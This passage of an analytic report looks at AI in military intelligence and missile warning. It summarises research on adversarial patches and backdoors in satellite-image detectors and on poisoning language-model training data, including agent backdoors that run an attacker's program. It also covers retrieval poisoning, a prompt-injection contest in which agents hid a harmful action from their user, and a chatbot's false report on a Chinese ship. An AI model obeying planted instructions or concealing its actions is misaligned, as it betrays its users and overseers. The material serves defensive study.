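There is less evidence on backdoors than on patterns. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the first experiment on satellite images, by Brewer, Lin and Runfola. They added triggers to pictures of land use and road quality, changed the labels, and trained a standard image classifier on the mixture. The survey concludes that such backdoors seriously threaten these classifiers. In *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (2022), Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi then made the trigger harder to see by blending it into the whole image instead of stamping it on one spot.

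An attacker may need to poison only a small share of the training data. In *CIS-BA* (2025), which used ground-level video, the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attack's success levelled off once more than 0.9% of the training images contained the trigger, and the detector still worked normally on clean images. In a training set the size of Du's, 0.9% would be about 180 images.

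*BadDet+* (2026) gives a reason for doubt. In its tests on traffic signs, no amount of poisoned data could reliably make objects disappear unless the attacker also interfered with the training process. Poisoned data alone could make some types of detector mislabel objects, but only when more than half the data was poisoned. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different triggers and images and researchers do not all count poisoned examples in the same way. If *BadDet+* is right, however, a state that wanted a rival's model to overlook its launchers would probably need an insider or a compromised supplier, because adding a few doctored pictures to a public collection would not be enough.

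### Unfamiliar models and real satellites

Du and colleagues assumed that the attacker had complete knowledge of the detector. They consider this realistic if the victim uses open-source software and a worst case otherwise. An attacker without that knowledge has to design the pattern using a substitute model and hope that it also fools the real one.

Attacks designed against one model vary widely in how well they work against others. Du and colleagues note that patterns made for YOLOv2 worked poorly against its successor, YOLOv3. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reports success rates of up to 84% against models not used to create the attack. Its method, FogFool, adds computer-generated fog to an image to fool software that classifies whole scenes. The attacker would need access to the image file, since nobody can arrange real fog so precisely. *GeoThreat*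 (2026) extends such attacks to large models that interpret satellite images in words, and designs each altered image against several models at once so that it is more likely to fool another.

Good data for training a stand-in model is easy to find. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) published *xView*, a collection of satellite images with over a million labelled objects in 60 classes. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), the Pentagon's innovation unit and the US agency for satellite intelligence assembled it to encourage outside research. A rival could train on the same images but would not know what other data the agencies had added.

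Distance is a more basic obstacle. Each pixel in xView covers 30 centimetres of ground, so Du's roof pattern would occupy about four pixels by three and lose most of its detail. A missile launcher is much larger than a car and could carry a larger pattern. But a result from 60 metres up is still weak evidence that the method would work against a satellite several hundred kilometres away, and Du and colleagues somewhat overstate their findings when they call the threat to satellite imagery "palpable".

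Weather makes the detector less accurate as well as weakening the attack. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in light cut the detector's average precision from 56% to 34% with no pattern present. They conclude that accounting for such weather when designing a pattern doesn't make it more effective. Their confidence scores support this, but the detector's average precision was slightly lower against patterns designed with weather (4%) than without (6%), which suggests a small benefit.

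Satellites also pass over the same site repeatedly, so a pattern must work more than once to keep a launcher hidden. If a pattern hid a launcher on 80% of passes (an invented figure) and each pass were independent, the launcher would have about an 11% chance of staying hidden through ten passes. The true chance would probably be higher, because the same model analyzes the same pattern each time and the passes are therefore not fully independent.

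Analysts often compare images of a site from different dates to see what has changed, which creates another weakness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) notes that altering just one image in a pair can disrupt the comparison. An intruder who gained access to an archive could therefore do this by altering only the older image.

### Checks with infrared and radar

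An agency can check a photograph against data from other sensors, much as a warning crew checks a satellite's report against radar. *Boundary-Aligned Contribution Routing for Robust Optical--SAR Object Detection* (2026) explains that ordinary cameras give the most detail, while radar works better in darkness and bad weather but produces grainier pictures.

Infrared is probably a weaker check than radar. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes how to predict the way a printed pattern's colours will look to a heat camera, so that one pattern can deceive both visible-light and infrared sensors. In outdoor tests, a car with such a pattern on top stayed below the 0.5 threshold in both types of image from several angles. Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *MEC-Patch*, argue that earlier patterns like this depend too much on temperature and lose their effect when conditions change. Their alternative combines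 materials that give off different amounts of heat at the same temperature. It deceived detectors that use both visible and infrared images, but only in simulation.

Radar is harder to fool because its echoes depend on an object's shape and material more than on its colour. In *SAIPAS*, Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack with four metal reflectors placed on and around a vehicle, and calculated positions that would work even if the attacker did not know the radar's viewing angle. The model misidentified the target 69% of the time, but the attacker had complete knowledge of the model. Lemeire and colleagues report that nobody has yet physically demonstrated such an attack on imaging radar. Reflectors also add bright echoes, so they seem better suited to disguising a vehicle's type than to hiding its presence.

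These checks work best when separate models read each sensor and someone compares the results, but developers increasingly train one model on many sensors. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes Clay, a model trained on 70 million samples from radar and optical satellites. In a test of mapping land cover in Indonesia, Clay scored 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, against 0.41 and 0.37 for two other models. Its satellite images have a resolution of about 10 metres per pixel at best, so it suits watching roads and construction better than counting vehicles. Poisoned training data in such a model could affect its reading of every sensor at once, just as a shared computer can send a false alarm down two channels.

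Many organisations will adapt a public model of this kind instead of building their own. Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any single organisation to vet outside data and models fully. The benefit of a public model's prior training is sometimes small. NASA and IBM's public model, Prithvi, was only 0.6 percentage points better at mapping floods and 1.4 points better at mapping burned land than an identical model without that training.

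### What analysts would notice

A trained analyst who looked at the image would probably notice a multicoloured poster on a launcher's roof. But agencies adopt AI largely because, as Jingjie He writes, they lack the staff to examine every image. If analysts see only the images that the software has flagged, their review protects better against false alarms than against missed weapons, because they may well reject a ghost launcher but will never see the image of a launcher hidden from the software.

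Random checks can partly make up for this. As an invented example, suppose the software dismisses ten images that show hidden launchers, and analysts examine a random 5% of all the images it dismissed. They would have about a 40% chance of drawing at least one of the ten. If they found one, they would learn that the model had a problem, which matters more than finding a single launcher.

A rival could also try to exhaust analysts. Jingjie He suggests that camouflage designed to attract a detector could in theory create decoys and flood the system with false alarms. Fewer experiments have tried this than have tried to hide objects. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, left open whether a simple pattern in an empty field could make a model report a full car park.

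Radar is the hardest sensor to fool, but it is also the one for which human checking is weakest. Lemeire and colleagues point out that people find radar images hard to interpret, so an agency is likely to depend on software, and an attacker has less need to make a change look natural.

### Defences, and how attackers have beaten them

Designed patterns look unusual, so a second model can search for them. Van Etten pasted ten published patterns onto satellite images and trained a detector to find them. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false detections, was 0.999 out of 1. Disguising an object with such a pattern would do more harm than good, because the defender could find the object by detecting the pattern.

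Van Etten then designed 24 new patterns on drone images, some of them partly transparent. On average, they reduced the score for finding vehicles from 0.55 to 0.38, while a pattern detector trained on ten of them scored 0.68. The detector mostly missed two small black-and-white patterns, scoring 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten thinks this was mainly because they looked unlike the patterns used in training. All of these patterns existed only on a computer, but the experiment suggests that a pattern detector needs constant updating and that an attacker who keeps a new design secret has an advantage.

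Another defense is to clean each image before the model reads it, for example by compressing it or filtering out fine detail. This can remove an attack made of tiny pixel changes. FogFool survived both methods because its false fog consists of broad, smooth shapes. A filter strong enough to remove them would probably remove useful information too. Developers can also add attacked images to the training data, but generating them during training takes extra computing, and the resulting model is often somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

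Finding a backdoor is harder because the defender doesn't know the trigger. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. The first looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters, which is quick but works much less well on large models. The second works backwards from a suspected error to find a trigger that would cause it. This was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing.

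The chance of finding a backdoor depends on the attack and the type of model. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested an existing detection method on small everyday images. With 10% of the data poisoned, the method found 66% to 98% of backdoored models, depending on the attack, and an improved version found 88% to 100%. Both did much worse when the poisoned share was low, and a careful attacker would keep it low.

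Many of these methods also assume that an image has one correct label, whereas a satellite picture may contain hundreds of objects. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) discusses two defences designed for object detectors. The first works only against backdoors that make the detector mistake one specific class of object for another specific class, and the second works only on one family of detectors.

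Checking the training data before use should stop the crudest attacks, such as labelling launchers as trucks, but it may not stop an attacker who leaves the labels alone. When Reese and colleagues poisoned models that detect malicious PDF files, they added the trigger to harmless files that kept their correct labels. An inspector who compared each file with its label would have found nothing wrong. Records of where the data came from could help, because they do not depend on how an example looks.

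Even when a defender finds a backdoor, removing it completely without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Attempts to remove it can weaken it, but the owner can't be sure it is gone. The safer remedy is to train a new model on trusted data, which takes time and requires knowing which data to trust.

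## The false AI report about a Chinese ship in 2026

Intelligence analysts work with far more text than photographs, and by 2026 the US military was encouraging them to use language models on that text. A language model learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and write reports. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an error by a chatbot built on such a model nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

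This was an error, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that China, Iran or anyone else tampered with the data. But a planted falsehood could have followed the same path from a chatbot's answer to a military operation.

### From a cargo list to a boarding party

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, which CNN published on 18 September and the website nuclear-news reposted. An analyst in the US special operations command had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted signals from government files and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

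CNN could not learn what the cargo was, so it is hard to judge how bad the mistake was. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so even a human analyst might have hesitated over them. A language model can produce false statements, known as hallucinations, that are as fluent as true ones and may give no hint of doubt.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that military officials trust. Readers would normally assume that a person had weighed the sources. KGB officers in London sent cables that hid the weakness of their evidence in the same way, but those officers knew how weak it was.

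The report circulated across the US military, and forces prepared to intercept the ship. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN does not explain what prompted them to look. It may have been a review required before every boarding, in which case the safeguard worked, though very late, or one officer's suspicion, in which case the outcome depended much more on luck.

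All of this rests on people CNN did not name, and some details have less support than others.

| Claim | Unnamed sources CNN cites for it |
|---|---|
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two |
| Military aircraft were in the air | Two, one of whom also described the boarding preparations |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One |
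| Chatbots have made similar errors elsewhere in US intelligence | One |

The Pentagon and the Pacific special operations command, where the intelligence about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Two other articles repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it: the Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

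The claim that the incident almost started a war is one person's judgement. There is a partial precedent from 1993, when the United States wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched the ship in a Saudi port and found none. The dispute angered China but did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous than an agreed search in port. But the *Yinhe* case shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without AI, and that a confrontation over it need not lead to war.

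### Chatbots across the US military

Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024) reported that American intelligence agencies were still wary of generative AI and thought it should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to give its three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported in August that staff could choose among chatbots from three companies.

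Oversight has grown more slowly. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a congressional audit reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety rules, with no common standard for verifying their output. Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically, and some older officials complained of pressure to produce reports faster.

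Even an accurate chatbot will produce mostly false alarms if analysts use it to look for something as rare as a nuclear cargo, for the same reason that most missile alarms in a calm period are false. A careful reviewer could tell the real alarms from the false ones, but software that writes a polished report on every alarm makes them all look equally well founded.

### False documents in the training data

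An adversary who wanted to cause such an error could start by tampering with the model's training data. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it copied from the public web. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests from a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Outsiders can influence pretraining more easily because anyone can publish a web page.

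*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained some ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens (word fragments). A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

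The team measured gibberish by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ])

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities that the model gives to the n tokens in a passage. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of each token as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely ones. The team considered the attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, it rose by more than 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. In the largest model, the 250 documents supplied about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

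The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments, where success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data a hundredfold. In one experiment, the backdoor made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the post-training stage so that a model would comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

The 250-document result falls far short of a method for corrupting intelligence. An analyst would notice gibberish at once, and a plausible false answer is harder to plant. The largest model in the experiment was also small by commercial standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training, and they found that more training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic says an attacker's main difficulty is getting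 documents into the training data, and argues that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers.

### Getting in and staying in

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulation, rather than posts on real sites, to estimate how often a false comment on someone else's web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of the sampled pages had comment sections. Software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which is a lot for one person but feasible for a state with automated accounts.

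Someone already seems to be trying this on a large scale. The Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Kremlin websites, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model whose developers filter the network out of their training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found the network's pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on, and signs that models had absorbed them. *TildeOpen LLM* also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. Many chatbots also search the web as they answer, so some of those stories may have come from live searches rather than training.

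Whether poison survives post-training seems to depend on what the attacker is trying to teach the model. Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference for one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after clean post-training, but the larger ones kept less than 15%. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) likewise reports that a later round of clean training deactivated a backdoor planted in an earlier round of post-training.

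In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend in agents, which are language models that can act on a computer as well as write. Their backdoor made an agent download and run an attacker's program when its input contained a trigger, and the backdoor survived a full, clean post-training process. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, the backdoor worked on 13% of test requests in the smallest model and 93% in the largest, which had 4 billion parameters. A request counted if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

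The most effective poisoned text stated the rule as a fact in normal prose, such as a technical note, instead of showing sample conversations. Such text would be harder to filter out. An everyday trigger would also suit an intelligence deception, because analysts would type it in their normal work. The name of a ship or missile base might work, though nobody has shown that such a trigger can produce a believable false assessment.

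The attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. The 93% result came from using about 500,000, or 0.1% of the training data. With 2,500 documents and a trigger made of rare characters, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but the results of Graf and colleagues suggest that larger models are less vulnerable to planted opinions. Neither team tested a model close to commercial size.

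Poisoned data in a commercial model could also affect classified networks. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Checking one company's chatbot against another's is sensible, but it offers less protection than it appears to if both were trained on the same web pages.

### False entries in the files a model searches

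Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. It lets a model use material that is newer or more secret than its training data, and the analyst's chatbot evidently had access to something of the kind. The attacker can leave the model alone and plant a false document where it will search. The document has to meet two conditions:

chance of success = (chance that the search returns the false document) × (chance that the model then gives the false answer)

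*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) summarises an experiment by Zou and colleagues that achieved high success rates with only five false passages for each targeted question. But when another researcher repeated the attack, the success rate fell as the collection grew from tens of documents to more than a thousand, because more genuine documents competed with the false ones. Intelligence archives are far larger, but on an obscure subject, such as the uses of one industrial part, they might hold only a handful of relevant documents, and five false ones could outnumber them.

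*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that planted content can affect many questions over many sessions, so one false entry could mislead several analysts who believe they are working independently. The defences it covers include tracking each document's source, limiting how much a retrieved passage can influence the answer, and controlling who may see which files. Tracking sources seems the most useful against foreign deception, since it would let an analyst see that a striking claim rests on one unfamiliar website.

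It is easier to restrict access to secret files than to public ones, and the chatbot in the ship case combined both in its answer. A state could put false shipping records or technical pages on the web, or send misleading radio messages that it expects the Americans to intercept. Sending misleading messages is as old as signals intelligence, but software that combines intercepted messages with web pages might treat them as confirming each other.

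### Hidden instructions in text

A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. Attacks that exploit this are called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest held to measure the danger. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in emails, web pages and other material that agents would read. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user.

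Attacks succeeded against all 13 models in the contest, from 0.5% of attempts on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant. In one scenario, an instruction in a marketing email led the model to mark a message about an urgent deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary, though it was the most important item. An intelligence agency would face the same problem if an instruction in a captured document caused its software to omit reports of missile movements. Unlike the ship report, which was a false alarm, this would cause a missed warning.

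Even attacks that rarely succeed are a risk, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the contestants could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues describe their figures as an upper bound for attacks of this type. A foreign intelligence service trying to reach a classified chatbot would probably see neither the conversation nor the result. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

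### What it would take to repeat the ship error on purpose

Publishing false documents would probably be the easiest way to reproduce the ship error. The attacker wouldn't need access to an American network or need to know which model the analyst uses, and the documents could appear within days. Poisoning the training data would take much longer, and the attacker might never find out whether it had worked. Hiding instructions in a document could also be quick, but they might look suspicious to anyone who opened it.

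A deliberate deception might also have survived the review that stopped the real report. Officials traced the finding back and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. If someone had planted the evidence, officials would have found documents that did describe the cargo as nuclear components, and the chatbot's answer would have looked like a fair summary. To detect the deception, they would have needed separate evidence, such as a source in the port or photographs of the loading. The review would have worked better against a poisoned model, since the documents would not have supported its answer.

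It is less clear who would want to cause such an incident. China would have little reason to invite armed Americans onto its own ship unless it wanted to embarrass them. A third country that hoped to draw the two into conflict would have more to gain, as would a smuggler who wanted the navy to chase the wrong vessel.

### Maven and the strike on a school in Minab

Nobody caught a far more serious error in the same war, when a US strike hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. US commanders were using the Maven Smart System, an AI system made by the American company Palantir, to help find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that it helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

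US officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, correct information existed but did not reach the people who needed it, and no enemy had falsified anything.

It is still unclear what part AI played. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The system reportedly ran Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. An old database entry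 could have caused the strike without any AI, as such entries have in earlier wars.

AI could still have made the error harder to catch by increasing the pace. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, although planners may have reviewed many of them before the war. The Decoder reports that Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill its jobs. A shortage of specialists would weaken the check on any list of targets, whether a person or a program had drawn it up.

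### How a nuclear error would differ

The officials who stopped the boarding had time, because a cargo ship moves slowly and a navy can follow it for days. They could also have called off the operation after it began. A president considering launch on warning would have a few minutes to decide and could not recall the missiles after launch.

Slower nuclear intelligence allows more time for checking, but its errors may be harder to expose. If the Americans had boarded the ship, they would have opened the containers and learned the truth within hours. There is no equivalent test for a false report that a rival is preparing its missiles for war. The rival's denials would prove nothing, and if it raised its own alert in response to American precautions, the report would seem correct.

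An error in conventional intelligence can also make a nuclear error more likely. Shanahan urges leaders of nuclear-armed states to examine the risks of AI in conventional sensors and intelligence as well as in nuclear command systems. The ship report came from a conventional command, but it concerned nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed country. If armed Americans had seized the ship on a false charge, Chinese leaders might well have taken the chatbot's mistake for a pretext. If shots had followed, both governments would have had more reason to expect an attack, and their warning crews would have found the next false alarm easier to believe.

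## Automation in the missile-warning systems now being built

The American crews who would have to judge such an alarm are getting new equipment. In September 2026, the US Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had watched for missile launches since 1970. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the service is preparing to field their successors. The new system will have many more satellites, and the officials in charge want AI to interpret much of the data.

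### What the United States is building

For now, most missile warning from high orbits comes from six infrared satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Space Force would replace them with four, two above the equator and two in polar orbits, because it also plans to rely on large numbers of satellites in lower orbits. The low-orbit satellites should be able to follow a missile after its engines burn out and help track hypersonic weapons, which can change course and fly too low for distant radars to detect early.

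The Pentagon buys the low-orbit satellites in batches about every two years and will have to replace each batch roughly five years after launch, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). The programme was already behind schedule and over its first cost estimates, and GAO thought the Pentagon had overestimated how ready some of the parts were. In October 2026, SpaceX was preparing to launch another 21 data-relay satellites (Spaceflight Now, *SpaceX to make another attempt to launch 21 data satellites*, 2026).

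Data from space will also guide Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump announced in May 2025. Trump promised a success rate "very close to 100 percent". *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), calls that claim extraordinary and points out that nobody has yet demonstrated the system. The table shows the progress made on each part.

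| Part | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Six SBIRS satellites | In service |
| Four larger replacements | Under contract; first launch due in March 2026 at the earliest |
| Low-orbit satellites for tracking and data relay | Under contract; launches under way but behind schedule |
| Interceptors in orbit | Twelve companies under agreement to build prototypes by 2028 |
| Golden Dome's command software | In testing |
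| AI to combine data on missile and space threats | Proposed; bids due on 24 September 2026 |

The later parts may never be built. The Pentagon had committed 90% of Golden Dome's funding by August 2026, according to Aerospace America's *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026). In the same month, the general in charge warned that the shield would not exist unless Congress made its funding a priority, according to Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026). Novelly adds that a year earlier the Pentagon had forbidden officials to talk about the programme.

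### The jobs planned for AI

Existing warning software mostly follows rules written by engineers, but the Pentagon now wants software that draws much broader conclusions. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys technology from commercial companies, set out the requirements in a call for bids titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*.

The software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and look for patterns that human analysts could not find. It would have to deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and ideally within two. Some results would appear on screens for people to read, and others would go straight to automated command systems. The call for bids shows what the Pentagon thinks AI can do with missile data, but it does not name nuclear warning as a use, so the software might never reach the crews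 who would alert the president.

Golden Dome's leaders also want AI to speed up decisions. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told a conference in September 2026 that the command system could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move towards more automation as a threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote these remarks in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and explain that speed matters because an interceptor in orbit can hit a rising missile only while its engines are burning, and a large attack would present hundreds of targets at once.

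A long-range missile burns its engines for only the first few minutes of flight, but on Blair's timeline ground radars confirm an attack only after ten to fifteen minutes. The decision to fire at a rising missile would therefore have to rest on infrared data, without the radar confirmation that the United States wants for a nuclear warning. Firing an interceptor at nothing would be a fairly minor mistake, but destroying a Chinese or Russian space rocket that the software had mistaken for a missile would be an attack on a nuclear-armed country.

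Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome, but they ask who would decide that a threat had accelerated, and what would happen if an opponent learned how to trigger a switch to more automated operation. An opponent who could fake a modest threat might trigger that switch before trying a larger deception. The first large tests covered command software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). But Gopalaswamy and Dant reviewed the contracts awarded so far and found some for sensors and interceptors but none that specified the rules for connecting them.

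The Golden Dome missile shield is meant partly to stop decapitation strikes, which try to kill a country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because five missiles were too few for a first strike. A crew that expects decapitation strikes may be unable to dismiss an alarm for that reason, because such a strike might use only a few missiles.

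The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the US military is increasingly using AI to predict when an opponent will launch a nuclear weapon, so that it can stop the missile on the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing. DIU has also called for bids on software that can predict what a threat will do next. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, warns that a prediction may prompt leaders to act early even if it gives them no target. Such a prediction is more like RYaN than a satellite alarm, because there is no exhaust plume or radar track to check it against.

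### China and Russia

China is developing what it calls an early-warning counterstrike, which is essentially launch on warning. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military, summarised by Erickson (2025), China's satellites can detect a long-range missile about 90 seconds after launch. An alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes, and large ground radars can then probably corroborate it. These times are close to the American ones. The blog Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle (2024) interpreted the previous year's report as showing that Chinese forces had already rehearsed such a launch, but acknowledged that outsiders could not know exactly what the exercise was testing.

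The Jamestown Foundation, a US research group, thinks China is unlikely to automate retaliation, but is more worried about how China would judge whether an attack is under way. Chinese experts are interested in merging data from different kinds of sensor and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. Jamestown argues that merging the data and relying on AI to judge alarms could both undermine dual phenomenology, the practice of confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor. A Chinese commander might then receive a single high-confidence assessment, without the conflicting displays that American officers saw in 1980.

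In an older assessment, the US think tank CSIS reported the opposite concern, that China might fail to detect a real attack. It added that launching on warning would require much more reliable sensors. Better satellites reduce the danger of missing an attack, but a false alarm is more dangerous once a country plans to launch on warning. China is also new to running missile-warning systems. Even the United States, after running them for about twenty years, had false alarms caused by a test scenario and a faulty chip.

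Much less is public about Russia. It has been launching a new type of infrared warning satellite since 2015 and has built large radars around its borders. In 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged at least one of those radars, which might have left Russian crews with fewer ways to check a satellite alarm. SIPRI (2024) found only signs of interest in using machine learning for air and missile defence, including a reported plan for AI control of the S-500, which is designed to shoot down aircraft and missiles. None of this shows whether Russia uses machine learning to judge launch warnings.

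### Where false data could enter

A warning satellite measures how bright an infrared source is and how it moves. The retired American satellites detected forest fires and volcanoes for decades, but these stay in one place. A convincing fake would have to climb and accelerate like a missile for several minutes, and the simplest way to produce one is to launch a real rocket. In 1995, Russian radar crews took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible submarine-launched missile, and the alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, even though Norway had announced the launch in advance. A state could cause a similar scare on purpose with one or two rockets, but it could hardly fake hundreds of launches this way.

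Decoys work better later in the flight, when a missile can release light balloons that travel alongside the warhead. The balloons could make a small attack look large or hide the warhead among harmless objects. DIU says existing tools struggle to distinguish objects flying close together, which is one reason it wants AI.

Attackers might also exploit the data links. Low-orbit satellites will pass data to one another by laser before it reaches the ground. A laser beam is narrow, which makes it hard to intercept or imitate, but The Cipher Brief cites a GAO finding from February 2025 that the Pentagon had not fully shown that the technology works in space. Hersman and colleagues describe how an attacker could instead take control of a satellite by imitating the command signal from the ground. Proper encryption should prevent this, but if it failed in a relay network, the attacker might reach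 data from many sensors instead of one.

Once data from all the sensors reaches the same software, that software becomes the most valuable target. The four larger replacement satellites will depend on a single ground system, FORGE, for command and control, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. DIU's proposed software would also process intelligence reports alongside sensor data. A false report like the one about the Chinese ship could then affect how the software interpreted a flash of heat, within five seconds. Officers have always considered other intelligence when interpreting an alarm, but they could ask where a report came from.

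DIU has anticipated part of this problem by requiring bidders to show the software's reasoning, its confidence and the provenance of its data. These records would be more useful to an analyst with an hour than to a crew with three minutes. DIU also wants the software's analyses saved for training models, and gives bidders credit for automated retraining. Unless somebody checks those analyses first, this could create a feedback loop like RYaN's.

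### Faking a launch and hiding one

An attacker outside the network would probably find it harder to fake a large attack than to hide one for a few minutes. Faking one requires producing hundreds of plausible tracks, in infrared and then on radar, and keeping them consistent for up to half an hour. Hiding a launch completely is also very hard, because the exhaust is bright and several satellites may have it in view. But an attacker may only need to delay the warning or make it doubtful.

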